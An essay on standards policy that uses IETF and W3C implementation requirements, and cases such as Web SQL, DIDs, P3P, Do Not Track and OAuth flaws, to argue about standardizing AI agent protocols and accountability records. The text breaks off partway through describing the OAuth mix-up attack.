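# Requiring independent implementations before standardizing AI agent accountability and safety

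## The two-implementation requirement and who applies it

An implementation requirement bars a technical specification from reaching a given status until separate groups, usually two, have built it and shown that their versions work together. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains protocols such as those for email and encrypted connections, has such a rule. So does the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which standardizes the formats and interfaces that web browsers use. The two bodies apply the requirement at different stages and with different strictness, which matters to anyone writing a similar rule for AI systems.

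A specification describes how something must behave, in enough detail that people can build it. Its binding sentences, called normative requirements, usually contain the word MUST or SHOULD in capitals. A standard is a specification that a recognized body has adopted so that many parties can rely on one text. An implementation is something built by following the specification, usually working software. Two implementations interoperate if they work together as the specification intends, for example when one company's browser loads a page from another company's server.

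The people who write a specification usually build the first implementation, called the reference implementation. It shows that the design can work, but it is weak evidence that the text is sufficient on its own. Its builders settled many small questions in meetings and by email, so they fill gaps in the document without noticing. A second team that has only the document must guess, and a wrong guess often comes to light when the two programs are run together.

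Suppose a specification requires an AI agent to send the time its permission expires with each request, but doesn't give the unit. The team that wrote the specification counts in seconds from the start of 1970, as much software does, and its own agent and server work together because both use seconds. A second team counts in milliseconds, which is also common. When the second team's server receives a time from the first team's agent, it reads the number as a date in January 1970 and refuses the request. Somebody notices within minutes, and the first team adds "in seconds" to the text. But when the second team's agent sends a time to the first team's server, the server reads it as a date more than fifty thousand years away and keeps accepting requests after the permission has expired. A test that checks only whether requests go through will pass, so somebody has to send an expired permission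 on purpose to find the fault.

### Agents, evaluations and safety frameworks

An AI agent is a system, now usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal with some independence by taking actions such as searching files, running programs, placing orders or handing work to other agents. An agent protocol specifies the messages that agents exchange with tools, online services and one another. A well-known example is the Model Context Protocol, which the AI company Anthropic published in 2024. Some specifications also cover accountability records, which are logs or signed statements that an outsider can use to establish what an agent did and on whose authority.

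An evaluation is a defined test of an AI system's abilities or behavior. The definition covers the tasks, the software that runs them, and the scoring method. A safety framework is a document in which a developer or regulator sets risk thresholds and the measures required when a system reaches them.

Agent protocols and accountability records are close to what the IETF and W3C already handle, and the IETF held a session called "agentproto" at its July 2026 meeting. Evaluations are less similar, but two teams can still build the same evaluation from the same description and compare the scores. A safety framework is not software, so implementing one has to mean that an assessor applies its text to a set of facts about a system and reaches a decision.

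### The IETF's rule since 1996

The IETF publishes its documents in a numbered series, the Requests for Comments (RFCs), many of which are not standards. For those that are, *The Internet Standards Process* (Bradner, 1996), which IETF participants mostly call RFC 2026, set out three successive levels: Proposed Standard, Draft Standard and Internet Standard. The Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), a committee of the IETF's chair and area directors, decides every step.

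The implementation requirement applied at the middle level, Draft Standard, where a specification needed "at least two independent and interoperable implementations from different code bases" and enough successful use in operation. Two products that grew from the same source code did not qualify, since both could carry the same misreading of the text. Bradner defined "interoperable" strictly, as functionally equivalent, or interchangeable as parts of the system in which the implementations were used. If the technology needed a patent license, each builder had to have gone through the licensing process separately, which is a reasonable check on whether a stranger can get a license.

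The rule covered every option and feature, and a specification could advance only after dropping any that two implementations had not demonstrated. Dusseault and Sparks (2009), in *Guidance on Interoperation and Implementation Reports*, reproduced part of a report on RTP, a protocol for live audio and video. The report went through the features one at a time and named the programs that had exchanged each type of message. It listed one feature, a way of sending RTP over the older transport protocol TCP, as a failure. Nobody knew of any implementation, and the feature had been removed from the text. A rule of this form is easy to satisfy for authors who are willing to cut, because they lose only the untested feature.

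The chair of the working group, the IETF team that writes a specification, had to document which implementations qualified, how their builders had tested them against each other, and which features each one supported. These reports varied a good deal. Dusseault and Sparks quoted one that was a single sentence naming some vendors, including Cray, IBM and HP, with no explanation of how anyone knew that their products worked together. Their guidance, RFC 5657, told report writers to explain how they got their information and to disclose whether clarifications on a mailing list had greatly helped the builders. Disclosure matters because a builder who got the answer by email has not tested whether the specification is clear on its own. The guidance also gave a working definition of "independent" as different people, at different organizations, using different code and protocol libraries. It loosened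 the rule on features slightly by letting the IESG, as an exception, keep an important option that nobody had implemented.

Two years later the IETF gave up the middle level. Housley, Crocker and Burger (2011), in *Reducing the Standards Track to Two Maturity Levels*, explained why. The vast majority of specifications entered the ladder at Proposed Standard and never left it, and very few had climbed at all in the preceding decade. Their document, RFC 6410, merged the two upper levels into one, Internet Standard, with four criteria:

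1. At least two independent, interoperating implementations exist, and they have wide deployment and a record of successful operation.
2. No reported error in the text would stop a newcomer's software from working with the software already in use.
3. The specification has no unused features that add greatly to the complexity of building it.
4. If builders need a license for patented or otherwise controlled technology, at least two of them have separately and successfully obtained one.

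The IETF still requires two implementations, but the evidence they must provide has changed. Under the 1996 rule, a group could collect much of its evidence in a laboratory, from a protocol that few people used yet. Since 2011 the evidence has had to come from wide deployment, and the IETF no longer asks for a formal interoperability report because it considers deployment and use enough to show that implementations work together. This is sensible for a widely used protocol, since daily use by thousands of operators is better evidence than a short laboratory test. But the evidence comes late, when many products already contain any mistakes in the text and changing it is expensive.

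The rule on features also became weaker. Under the 1996 rule, an option had to be removed unless two implementations had demonstrated it. Now an unused option blocks advancement only if it makes the specification much harder to implement, and an option that a single product uses doesn't count as unused. An Internet Standard can therefore contain a small optional feature that no two implementations have exercised together. The 1996 version is probably the better one to borrow for a security-relevant protocol, where small options can do a lot of damage.

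The IETF is now rewriting the text of its standards process. *The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026) combines RFC 2026, RFC 5657, RFC 6410 and several other documents into one, and keeps the four criteria almost word for word. The draft keeps RFC 5657 only as optional reading for people who want to run interoperability tests.

On the latest evidence, the draft has not become an RFC. The IETF's *Process Document Consolidation (procon)* page showed version 11, dated 1 July 2026, in last call, the final round of comments inside the working group. Minutes from the IETF (2026) show the group agreeing on further changes on 23 July, and the group's IETF mailing list had no notice of publication as of 17 September. Slides for the July IETF plenary still directed participants to RFC 2026 "and updates to those". Publication would change little here, because the group aims to record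 current policy and has avoided adding new process.

### Proposed Standard, where most specifications stop

These requirements apply to the highest level of standard. For a Proposed Standard, the lowest level, Bradner wrote that usually "neither implementation nor operational experience is required", and Salz and Bradner keep the sentence. Such experience still counts strongly in a specification's favor. A Proposed Standard needs a stable design, settled choices and substantial community review, meaning that people have read the document carefully.

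The IESG can make an exception and ask for evidence of implementation or use first. It may do so when a text would substantially change the internet's core protocols, or when the behavior it describes could have large effects on how the internet runs. An agent protocol that lets software spend money or change records on a large scale would arguably meet the second condition, so the IETF could require implementation before making it a Proposed Standard, without changing its rules.

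The IETF's advice on using Proposed Standards has changed considerably. In 1996 Bradner told implementers to treat them as immature and advised against deploying them where disruption would matter. Salz and Bradner, recording current policy, describe them as good enough to deploy on the internet, subject to revision if problems turn up. That is a fair account of how people use them. But Proposed Standard, the entry level, now has the standing that Draft Standard once had, and the IETF has not extended Draft Standard's implementation requirement to it.

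OAuth 2.0 and TLS 1.3 show that a specification can become widely used without ever advancing beyond Proposed Standard. OAuth 2.0 lets a person give one application limited access to an account held with another service, without handing over the password. The RFC Editor's *RFC 6749 on The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* announced it as a Proposed Standard in October 2012. In 2026 the IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth)* page still listed it at that level, with three later RFCs that update it. TLS 1.3 is the current version of the protocol that encrypts the connection between a browser and a website. Rescorla (2018) published it as RFC 8446, *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, a Proposed Standard. A revised edition by the same author replaced it in July 2026, and the RFC Editor's *RFC 9846 on The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (2026) lists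 that edition as a Proposed Standard too.

Both protocols have far more than two independent implementations and are among the most widely used on the internet. Their status as Proposed Standards means only that nobody has had to prove this, before publication or since. A reader therefore can't tell from the label whether separate teams have implemented a given RFC and made their versions work together.

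The ladder has a further consequence for anything that rests on these two. A standards-track specification normally must not depend on another that stands at a lower level. An agent protocol that used OAuth 2.0 for its permissions would therefore normally remain a Proposed Standard for as long as OAuth did, however many teams had built it and however well their versions worked together. (Best practices, which the IETF publishes in a separate series, never climb the ladder and so never meet the requirement.)

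### W3C's rule

W3C calls its finished standards Recommendations. A working group takes a document through working drafts to a stage called Candidate Recommendation, when W3C considers the design complete enough for outsiders to build. According to a summary by W3C (2020), the group must "be able to show implementation and interoperability experience" to go further.

The November 2023 version of W3C's Process Document (W3C, 2023) required a group to state, on entering Candidate Recommendation, how it would demonstrate "adequate implementation experience", and then to show that experience before the document could move toward final publication. Naming the test in advance makes it harder for the group to settle later for whatever evidence exists. The group could also mark features as "at risk" and, if they were not implemented, drop them without publishing a new Candidate Recommendation. W3C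 still has this gentler form of the IETF's old rule on untried options, which the IETF itself has in effect dropped.

The requirement for two implementations comes from the charters, the documents that set up each working group and define its task, not from the general rule. Capadisli (2025), in *Restarting W3C QA*, a presentation at W3C's annual meeting, described the usual success criterion as at least two independent interoperable implementations of every feature, with open test suites to verify it. A test suite is a collection of conformance tests, which automatically check one implementation against the stated requirements. Each group adopts the two-implementation convention separately, so anyone judging whether a W3C specification met its requirement should begin with the charter.

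The Process Document does give a number in one place, for changes to a Recommendation that W3C has already published. The group must show that at least two different implementers have put all the changes into at least two distinct products, and that the products pass a test suite with extensive coverage of the changes. A note describes this condition as stricter than the general criteria, which confirms that a group can meet the general criteria with less. The evidence must be in writing, and W3C's staff must make it permanently public. A member's representative who doubts the evidence after publication can ask for a formal review, and the staff may undo the change if the review finds that the evidence fell short. Of the versions of the rule at either body, this is the most useful model for a drafter, because it specifies who may challenge the evidence and what happens if the challenge succeeds.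 However, a charter can define an "alternative streamlined verification" that takes the place of the two products.

The staff may also let a new Recommendation advance with minimal implementation experience if there is a compelling reason, which they must then give to the member organizations reviewing the document. How much the rule matters therefore depends on the staff's judgment and on what people count as an implementation. Disagreement over what counts as one has led to formal objections, according to W3C's wiki page *Implementation*.

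On 18 August 2025, W3C replaced the 2023 text with a version that removes the stage between Candidate Recommendation and Recommendation, so member organizations now review the Candidate Recommendation directly (W3C, 2025). W3C called the change administrative and stated that it "maintains the qualifications for Recommendation". The requirement to show implementation experience before final publication therefore still applies.

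### Before publication or after it

W3C judges the evidence before it grants Recommendation status, while the group still has a reason to produce it. A group that cannot show implementations does not get its Recommendation unless the staff make an exception. The IETF gives a specification its RFC number and first standards-track status without asking for implementations. By then its authors have most of what they wanted, a stable text that companies can cite in contracts and build into products. Advancing to Internet Standard brings a number in another series and requires more work, so it's not surprising that Housley, Crocker and Burger found so few groups doing it. Their reform removed some of the work but did not change the incentive to advance.

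The IETF has reasons to publish a specification before it requires implementations. Bradner listed both timeliness and prior implementation and testing among the goals of the process, and acknowledged that they are in tension. Early publication gives outside developers a fixed text to build from, and developers are often reluctant to invest in a document that may change next month. W3C addresses the same problem by publishing a Candidate Recommendation, with a comment period of at least 28 days, largely so that people will implement it before it becomes final. If too few people do, the standard is delayed.

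The order matters for agent protocols because products tend to ship soon after a specification appears, and sometimes before. Under the IETF's ordinary rules, an agent protocol could become a Proposed Standard and enter wide use with that label when only its authors had implemented it.

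## What W3C's requirement stopped and what it let through

W3C asks for implementations before it finishes a standard, so its archive shows what such a requirement does in practice. Web SQL Database, a way for web pages to store data, failed the requirement in 2010 although more than one browser already had it. Decentralized Identifiers passed in 2022 over the objections of three browser makers. Two web privacy specifications, P3P and Do Not Track, had software that worked as designed, but neither gave users a privacy promise they could rely on.

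### Web SQL Database

Web SQL Database let a web page keep data in a small database inside the browser, so the page could work offline, and query it in SQL, the usual language for databases. *Web SQL Database* (Hickson, 2010) describes the programming interface in detail, including the steps for opening a database and the eight error codes a browser can report. Its only rule for the query language, which is most of what a developer would use, is that browsers must support the same SQL dialect as version 3.6.19 of SQLite, a free database engine that can be built into other programs. The entry for SQL in its reference list is only a note that the precise dialect has not yet been specified.

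Every browser maker interested in the feature had built it on SQLite. The working group needed independent implementations to go further but had none, so in November 2010 it published the text as a Working Group Note, which carries no endorsement from W3C's members. Barstow, who put the decision to the group, passed on the editor's view that a bare reference to SQLite "isn't acceptable for a standard". He also repeated the editor's standing offer to write a proper specification of the dialect if anyone wanted to build an independent engine, but nobody accepted.

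Two browsers that both contain SQLite give the same answer to any query, including queries the specification doesn't cover. They would agree even if Hickson had left the section on SQL blank, because their builders never had to rely on it. Their agreement is therefore no evidence of how good the specification is.

For example, standard SQL requires each column of a table to hold a fixed type of data, but SQLite does not, as Malhotra, of the database company Oracle, pointed out during the debate. A page could store the word "unknown" in a column meant for whole numbers, and every browser that used SQLite would accept it. A browser with a stricter engine would reject it, and the page would break. The builders of that browser would have to study SQLite itself to find out why. Tests comparing two browsers that both used SQLite would not have exposed the difference.

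Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, had refused to implement the feature for this sort of reason. In a comment under Mozilla's *Beyond HTML5* (2010), Arun Ranganathan told a disappointed developer that someone would first have had to standardize a subset of SQL for the web. Mozilla also worried that if the standard was whatever SQLite did, later changes to SQLite could change the web, and the major browsers' release schedules would depend on one outside project. Google later quoted this concern in Chrome for Developers' *Deprecating and removing Web SQL*.

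Many developers thought W3C had made a bad mistake. Maynard (2011) asked on a W3C mailing list whether Web SQL had really been dropped because SQLite was too good, and called that "a catastrophic failure of the W3C process". Lawson (2014), in the blog post *Web SQL Database: In Memoriam*, mourned the loss of a complete, familiar database with full-text search. W3C's group had worked instead on IndexedDB, a simpler store without SQL, which every major browser except Safari had shipped by 2014. Lawson had used both and preferred Web SQL.

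These complaints are fair as judgments of SQLite, which was excellent, and a rule requiring a second engine doesn't take quality into account. But W3C was being asked to publish a text that a stranger could build from, and it did not have one. The group could still have had its standard if a company had paid for a second engine, or even if someone had written the dialect down and a second team had tried to implement it, but no company did either.

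Browsers that already had Web SQL kept it for years after W3C's decision, because a standards body can't stop companies from shipping features it has declined to standardize. Apple dropped Web SQL in 2019. Google removed it from Chrome only in 2023, thirteen years after W3C stopped work, and cited the lack of support from other browser makers as one reason. Sites that had come to depend on it had to move their data.

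### Decentralized Identifiers

A decentralized identifier, or DID, is a name for a person, organization or thing that doesn't require a central registry. It begins with "did:" followed by the name of a method, as in did:web or did:key. The method is a set of rules for creating identifiers of that type and finding each one's document, which can hold, for example, the owner's cryptographic keys. W3C's DID Core specification standardized the form of the identifier and the format of the document but left the methods to others.

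By count alone, the evidence was strong. The group's charter asked for at least two independent implementations of each feature. In answering the objections, Sporny (2021), the founder of the company Digital Bazaar, reported that the public registry held 112 methods and that the builders of 47 had submitted test results. The test suite covered 137 features, and the vast majority of the 47 passed on every feature they had implemented.

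Google, Apple and Mozilla nevertheless filed formal objections when W3C put the text to its members in 2021. Reed and Sabadello recorded their wording in *14C/ Formal Objections on the DID Spec*, notes from a conference session. Google argued that DID Core is useful only together with methods, and that no method in the registry had got beyond "provisional" status. It asked W3C to wait until at least three methods were also ready to become Recommendations. As a precedent, it cited the 1994 document that standardized the general form of web addresses along with ten schemes, such as http and ftp. Another objector, not named in the notes, wanted at least one method that would work "out of the box".

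Mozilla went furthest. Çelik, in *[wbs] response to 'Call for Review'*, wrote on its behalf that the specification had shown no practical interoperability, because it delegated that to a registry of more than fifty methods, none with interoperable implementations. He thought the design rewarded people for inventing a new method over joining an existing one, and he wanted the text sent back to Working Draft. (All three objectors also disliked methods that rely on energy-hungry blockchains, which no implementation test would have settled.)

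Two imaginary products illustrate the dispute. One handles identifiers of the method did:alpha and the other handles did:beta. Each produces documents in exactly the format that DID Core prescribes, so each passes the test suite. But if the first product is given an identifier that begins with did:beta, it can read the name but has no way to find the document, so the two products can't work together. The suite would miss this because it checked each product's output against the specification and didn't test whether one product could look up an identifier made by another. The group had therefore shown a great deal of conformance but not much interoperability.

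Sporny replied that some early drafts of the charter had included standardizing methods, but the group had negotiated that work out of its scope after several W3C members objected. The group now faced demands for the work that members had kept it from doing. He said the intended interoperability was in the identifiers and the document format, and the tests had shown it. Outside W3C, separate teams had also shown did:key and did:web working together in a program run by the US Department of Homeland Security. The large number of methods did not worry him, because the official registry of web address schemes lists 346 and nearly everybody uses only a handful.

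The reply is strong on procedure, since the group had met the criterion W3C gave it and the objectors, according to the notes, had contributed little during the work. But the objectors had the better argument on substance, and some of the specification's supporters partly conceded this. Microsoft had implemented DID Core and supported its publication, but it also asked the group to define one fully interoperable method that every product would have to include. One participant in the conference session said they had never worked on a specification that lacked such a mandatory set of features.

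The decision took most of a year. *Report for the DiD Formal Objections* (Le Hegaret, 2022) publicly records an exchange in which Google repeated its core objection that there would be no practical interoperability without interoperable methods. In an open letter, Sporny counted 40 member companies for publication and three against, and complained that a new procedure could let the objectors sit on the council judging their own objections. On 30 June, W3C announced in *Disposition of comments and Director's decision on DiD 1.0* (2022) that its Director had overruled all three objections after weighing input from the objectors, the working group and W3C's Technical Architecture Group. DID Core became a Recommendation on 19 July, and W3C (2022) presented it as a way for people and organizations to take greater control of their online information.

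Later events suggest that the objectors had found a real gap. W3C's *Decentralized Identifier Working Group Charter* (2024) gave the group a new mission of seeking "effective interoperability" through common rules for resolution, the step in which software finds the document behind an identifier. That July, the Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Letter of Intent to Promote DID Method Standardization* (2024) proposed standardizing a few methods, with test suites and at least two independent implementations. That work has been slow. Sporny (2026) reported in January that the community still had no consensus on which features should go into which methods.

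The resolution specification reached Candidate Recommendation in 2026 with much stricter conditions for leaving that stage. According to PPC Land's *W3C sets September 3 deadline for feedback on DID Resolution v1*, at least two implementations must interoperate. Each must also support at least two methods that have open specifications and that more than one implementation handles interoperably. Google had asked for something close to this five years earlier. The did:alpha and did:beta products, which would pass the 2021 test, would fail this one.

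### Counting implementations

Both disputes were about what counts as an implementation. Web SQL had enough implementations if each browser counted as one, but all of them used the same database engine. DID Core had 47 if a method that produces well-formed documents counts as an implementation. The number of products that could look up each other's identifiers would have been far lower, but the group's own tests did not measure it.

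W3C has long known about this vagueness. Zilles (2013), drafting new wording for its process, wrote that the requirements for showing implementation experience "are not precisely defined". The draft instead listed questions for the Director: whether each feature had an implementation and how the group had demonstrated it, whether several implementations interoperated, whether independent people had built them, and whether the public was using them. A specification can do well on one question and badly on another, and the draft didn't rank them.

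In 2024 W3C's Advisory Board, which guides its process, made "Interoperability and the Role of Independent Implementations" a priority project, aiming to develop a shared understanding of the word "implementation" because members had been fighting over its meaning. W3C still labelled the project's wiki page a stub, and the page listed as a related question how to judge implementation experience from independent browser engines. That question matters because browsers with different names often share one engine, just as the Web SQL browsers shared SQLite. The easiest protection for anyone drafting a similar rule is to define, before any evidence arrives, what counts as one implementation and which implementations have to work with each other.

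### P3P

Better counting of implementations would not have saved the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), a language in which websites could publish their privacy practices for software to read. W3C (2002) announced P3P as a Recommendation that April and compared it to a standard set of multiple-choice questions about how a site handles personal information. A browser could fetch a site's answers, compare them with its user's stated preferences, and act on the result.

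P3P had respectable evidence behind it. W3C's *World Wide Web Consortium Demonstrates P3P Implementations* (2000) describes a public test session in New York where five organizations, including Microsoft, showed software that read P3P policies, and IBM and PrivacyBot showed tools that wrote them. *The Platform for Privacy Preferences 1.0 (P3P1.0) Specification* (Cranor, Langheinrich and colleagues, 2000) then required three things before P3P could advance further. These were one complete reader built into a web browser or similar program, a second implementation of every function, and at least ten live websites publishing policies.

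They also wrote that P3P has no technical mechanism to make sites act according to their policies, and they looked to laws and self-regulation to enforce them. The conditions for becoming a Recommendation required ten live websites to publish policies, but none required anyone to check whether the sites handled data as their policies said.

Microsoft then gave websites a reason to misstate their privacy practices. Internet Explorer 6, 7 and 8 used a short form of P3P, the compact policy, to decide which cookies to accept. A cookie is a small file that a site leaves in the browser, often to recognize the visitor later, and a compact policy is a string of three- and four-letter codes sent with the cookie. By default, Internet Explorer rejected cookies from third parties, such as advertisers, if they had no compact policy or one that disclosed certain uses of personal data. A site could get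 its blocked cookies accepted by changing its practices or simply by changing the codes.

In January 2002, three months before P3P became a Recommendation, someone proposed adding an extra code to a compact policy, which Cranor (2002) described as basically meaning "just kidding". Internet Explorer would ignore the unknown code and accept the cookie. Cranor, who chaired the P3P group, wrote that the idea clearly violated the specification and that many thought the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would consider it deceptive.

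Eight years later, for *Token Attempt*, Leon, Cranor and colleagues (2010) collected compact policies from 33,139 websites and automatically checked them for nonexistent codes, missing required codes, and codes that contradicted each other. They found errors in 11,176, about 34 percent. Internet Explorer's default setting would have let through cookies from 98 percent of the sites with faulty policies. Only 21 percent of the sites had the full policy that the specification requires alongside the compact one.

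The share of sites with errors falls to about 24 percent when counted by domain name, because a few hosting companies ran many of the sites. Some errors were honest mistakes, such as two letters swapped or a code that had existed only in an early draft. Others are hard to explain that way. Amazon's whole policy was the invented code AMZN. Facebook's was HONK in 2009, and by 2010 it consisted of two real codes that only described how disputes would be resolved. A page on Microsoft's own support site recommended an invalid string of three codes to fix a problem with blocked cookies, and Leon and colleagues found that exact string 2,756 times. Outside certification did not help much. Of 391 sites that held a seal from the privacy certifier TRUSTe and sent a compact policy, 134 had errors.

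Better testing could have caught part of this. Internet Explorer looked only for objectionable combinations of codes, ignored codes it didn't recognize, and never checked whether the required ones were there. A conformance test using broken policies would have exposed all of these flaws. The P3P group had promised in 2000 to prepare test policies with syntax errors and to specify how software should respond to them.

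But one policy in the sample would have passed any test of this kind. A blog post on the site of the publisher O'Reilly offered readers a string of codes that would get a cookie past any privacy setting, and the string contained none of the errors that Leon and colleagues tested for. They found it on 4,360 sites, 13 percent of the total, and examined 30 of those by hand. Half had no readable privacy policy that the researchers could find, and none of the policies on the other half properly matched the codes. Independent browsers could all have read the string correctly and agreed on its meaning, and it would still have been false. Leon and colleagues expected stricter checks in Internet Explorer to lower the error rate over time, though they allowed that errors harder for software to detect might then become more common.

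They concluded that users could not rely on these policies unless regulators acted against companies that published false ones. Regulators from several countries had agreed in 2002 that a P3P policy was legally binding, but by 2010 the FTC had not brought a case over a machine-readable policy. W3C's requirement did stop the next version. *The Platform for Privacy Preferences 1.1 (P3P1.1) Specification* (Cranor, Dobbs and colleagues, 2006) ended as a Note because too few implementers supported it. The earlier version, which had the problem, had already been a Recommendation for four years.

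### Do Not Track

Do Not Track required much less of the software. A browser added one short line to each request to signal that the user did not want to be tracked. Microsoft's and Apple's browsers could send it by the spring of 2011 and Google's by late 2012. W3C set up a working group in September 2011 and divided the job into two documents. One defined the signal. The other, *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (Doty, West and colleagues, 2019), defined what a site should do on receiving it, as a set of practices "to which a server may claim adherence", though a site could also choose to claim nothing.

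Browser makers can send the signal at almost no cost, but advertising companies lose some income when they obey it, and the group's history reflects that difference. In 2013 the Digital Advertising Alliance, which represented the online advertising industry, quit the group, and Peter Swire, one of its chairs, left the same month. Consumer Watchdog's *Web Standards Group Plans To Continue Do-Not-Track Effort* reported W3C's promise to go on "with renewed momentum" and Swire's doubts. The chairs polled the members on whether to stop, but the group continued, and the compliance document reached Candidate Recommendation in April 2016.

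The compliance document advanced no further. W3C's *Tracking Protection Working Group Charter* (2016) gave the group another two years from January 2017. According to W3C's *Tracking Protection Working Group* page, the group spent that time mainly trying to show that the signal could serve the European Union's cookie consent rules. W3C closed the group on 17 January 2019 and published the compliance document as a Note five days later.

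While the Note on the signal was still a draft, members had argued about how to describe the failure. A draft statement blamed a shortage of W3C members willing to implement. Seltzer, of W3C's staff, answered that non-members' implementations count too, and that the problem was that too few sites had been willing to adopt the specification and browser makers had stopped development. Fielding, who was editing the text, rewrote it for readers who were not "wonks", and his final version cites insufficient deployment.

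The requirement worked here because the people applying it counted websites as implementers as well as browsers. If they had counted only browsers, Do Not Track would have been a success, since several browsers sent the signal correctly. The main lesson for drafters is that when one party sends a request and another has to act on it, the rule should require evidence from both, because evidence from the senders doesn't show what the receivers do.

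Even if sites had agreed to honor the signal, testing implementations together would not have shown whether they kept their promise. Two independent teams could confirm that the browser sends the signal and the site replies that it complies, exactly as the specification requires, while the site still records the visit and sells the data. Running two implementations together compares the message one side sent with the message the other received, so it tests whether strangers can build working software from the specification. To learn whether a site keeps its promise, someone has to inspect what it does with the data, and someone must be able to punish it for lying. The same will be true of an AI agent's log that records a human's approval for a payment, because two vendors' software can exchange and read that entry correctly even when no human approved anything.

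## OAuth: flaws that interoperating software did not reveal

Some flaws in OAuth let an attacker into a user's account even though the user's application and the service it connects to both follow the specification. For anyone who relies on a two-implementation rule, these flaws are more troubling than a website that breaks its promise about tracking.

### Letting an app read a calendar

Suppose a user wants a scheduling app to read her online calendar. If she gave the app her password, the app would have to store it and would have access to everything the password opens until she changed it. OAuth instead gives the app an access token, a string of characters that stands for a particular permission, such as reading this one calendar for the next hour.

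*The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (RFC 6749; Hardt, 2012) defined four roles. The user is the resource owner and the app is the client. The authorization server checks who the user is, asks for her approval and issues the token. The resource server holds the calendar and releases it to an app that presents a valid token. The calendar company may run both servers as one.

OAuth 2.0 offers several routes to a token. The one that security experts now recommend, the authorization code grant, works like this:

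1. The user asks the app to connect her calendar. The app sends her browser to the authorization server with the app's identifier, the address to return to, and a random value called the state.
2. She logs in at the authorization server and approves the request.
3. The server sends her browser back to the app's return address with the state and a one-time authorization code.
4. The app checks that the state is the one it sent. It then contacts the authorization server directly and exchanges the code for an access token.
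5. The app presents the token to the resource server and reads the calendar.

The app never learns the password. An app that runs on a company's own computers can also prove its identity in step 4 with a secret it shares with the authorization server. An app on people's phones can't keep such a secret, so the 2012 specification let it redeem a code without one.

### The 2009 flaw in OAuth 1.0

A small group of web developers finalized the first version of OAuth in October 2007 (Hammer-Lahav, *The OAuth 1.0 Protocol*, 2010). In April 2009 they issued an advisory about a session fixation flaw, and CGISecurity's *OAuth Session Fixation Security Flaw Discovered* (2009) quoted the advisory's description of the attack.

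In the calendar example, the attacker opens his own account with the scheduling app and asks to connect a calendar. The app prepares a link to the calendar company's approval page, with a request token that identifies this attempt. The attacker sends the link to the victim instead of following it himself. She clicks it and reaches the real approval page, which asks whether the legitimate scheduling app may read her calendar. If she agrees, the attacker returns to the app with the same request token and finishes the process, and the app connects her calendar to his account. The advisory warned that the victim could not detect any of this.

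The protocol had no step to check that the person who approved a request was the person who had started it. In ordinary use they are the same person, so traffic between apps and services had not exposed the omission. Twitter switched OAuth off while the developers looked for a fix, and reported that Yahoo and others had made similar decisions. Liquidmatrix Security Digest, which reprinted Twitter's statement, thought the flaw was obvious from the specification and wondered how everyone had overlooked it.

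The developers published a corrected version, Revision A, that June. It requires the service to create an unguessable verification code when a user approves a request, and to pass the code to the app through that user's browser. The app can't complete the authorization without the code. In the attack, the code would go to the victim's browser, so the attacker couldn't complete the authorization. Old software took longer to correct. SimpleSAMLphp's *Session fixation attack against the OAuth Request Token approval flow* (2016) warned users about the flaw in that project's OAuth module seven years later.

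### The dispute over OAuth 2.0

The IETF formed an OAuth working group in 2009 to write a successor. The successor's editor, Eran Hammer, had documented version 1.0 under the name Hammer-Lahav. He resigned in June 2012, after three years and more than two dozen drafts, and withdrew his name from the document. He explained his reasons in a blog post that July, *OAuth 2.0 and the Road to Hell*. Strubbl (2017) saved a full copy.

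Hammer thought OAuth 2.0 was less secure and less interoperable than OAuth 1.0. In OAuth 1.0, the app had to present its own credentials along with the token whenever it asked for data. OAuth 2.0 dropped that requirement and removed signatures from the core protocol, so anyone who obtains a basic token can use it, and only the encrypted connection protects it. He blamed a split between web developers, who wanted modest improvements to 1.0, and large companies, which wanted flexibility to fit their existing systems. The web developers drifted away during the long negotiations, and the group handled many remaining disagreements by leaving the choice to each implementer. As a result, Hammer wrote, "pretty much anything can be called OAuth 2.0 compliant".

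Others in the field thought he was exaggerating. Tschofenig (2012) wrote on an IETF mailing list that an editor had stepped down after losing a design argument, mainly over security, and that this was not uncommon. The Register's *OAuth 2.0 standard editor quits, takes name off spec* (2012) quoted Joe Gregorio, who had built software for both versions and found 2.0 much easier to implement.

The published specification does, however, support Hammer's view on interoperability. Hardt, who became its editor, wrote that the specification on its own "is likely to produce a wide range of non-interoperable implementations". Hammer described this warning as one of the group's compromises, along with renaming OAuth from a protocol to a framework.

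### Filling in the open choices

Hardt named three components that the text left partly or wholly undefined: how an app registers with an authorization server, how it learns what the server can do, and how it finds the server's addresses. Without them, developers had to configure each app by hand for each server. To add a second calendar company, the scheduling app's developer would have to read that company's documentation for the address of its login page and fill in a registration form on its website. The developer would also have to look up the company's term for permission to read a calendar, because Hardt let each server define its own terms.

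In *oauth is not a protocol* (2012), a project manager of the OAuth server at the Russian internet company Yandex complained about how much the specification left to implementers, starting with the servers' addresses. In *So you implemented an OAuth 2.0 API*, Parecki (2015) judged that most OAuth 2.0 implementations did not interoperate, but were often similar enough that a developer who knew one had little to learn to use another.

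Hammer had also predicted that most developers would build OAuth 2.0 insecurely. Chen, Pei and colleagues (2014) tested something close to that in *OAuth Demystified for Mobile Application Developers*. Of the more than 600 popular mobile apps they examined, 149 used OAuth, and 89 of those, about 60 percent, had implemented it incorrectly and were vulnerable. This was partly because the OAuth documents were confusing about, or omitted, points that mattered for security on phones. The rate may not apply to websites, for which OAuth was designed. Because the apps were popular, connecting an account presumably worked for their users, so developers could not detect the mistakes by checking that it worked.

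Later documents filled most of the gaps. In 2015 the IETF published a standard way for apps to register automatically, and in 2018 it published a standard file in which an authorization server lists its addresses and the features it supports. Other groups wrote profiles, which pick one setting for each open choice. The best known, OpenID Connect, adds login to OAuth so that an app can learn who the user is. FAPI is a stricter profile for banking and similar uses.

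The OpenID Foundation, which publishes both, began certifying OpenID Connect products in 2015. A company runs the foundation's test software against its own product and submits the results with a signed statement that the product conforms. Two products certified for the same profile have a much better chance of working together than two that only follow RFC 6749. But a certificate covers only the behavior that the test authors thought to test, and when certification began, nobody had yet shown that OAuth itself was missing a check.

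### The mix-up attack

Suppose the scheduling app now works with two calendar companies, Honest and Rogue, and an attacker controls Rogue. The app uses the same return address for both.

1. The user picks Rogue in the app. The app makes a note of her choice and sends her browser to Rogue.
2. Rogue doesn't ask her to log in. It sends her browser straight on to Honest, with the app's state value and the identifier that Honest assigned to the app, which is public.
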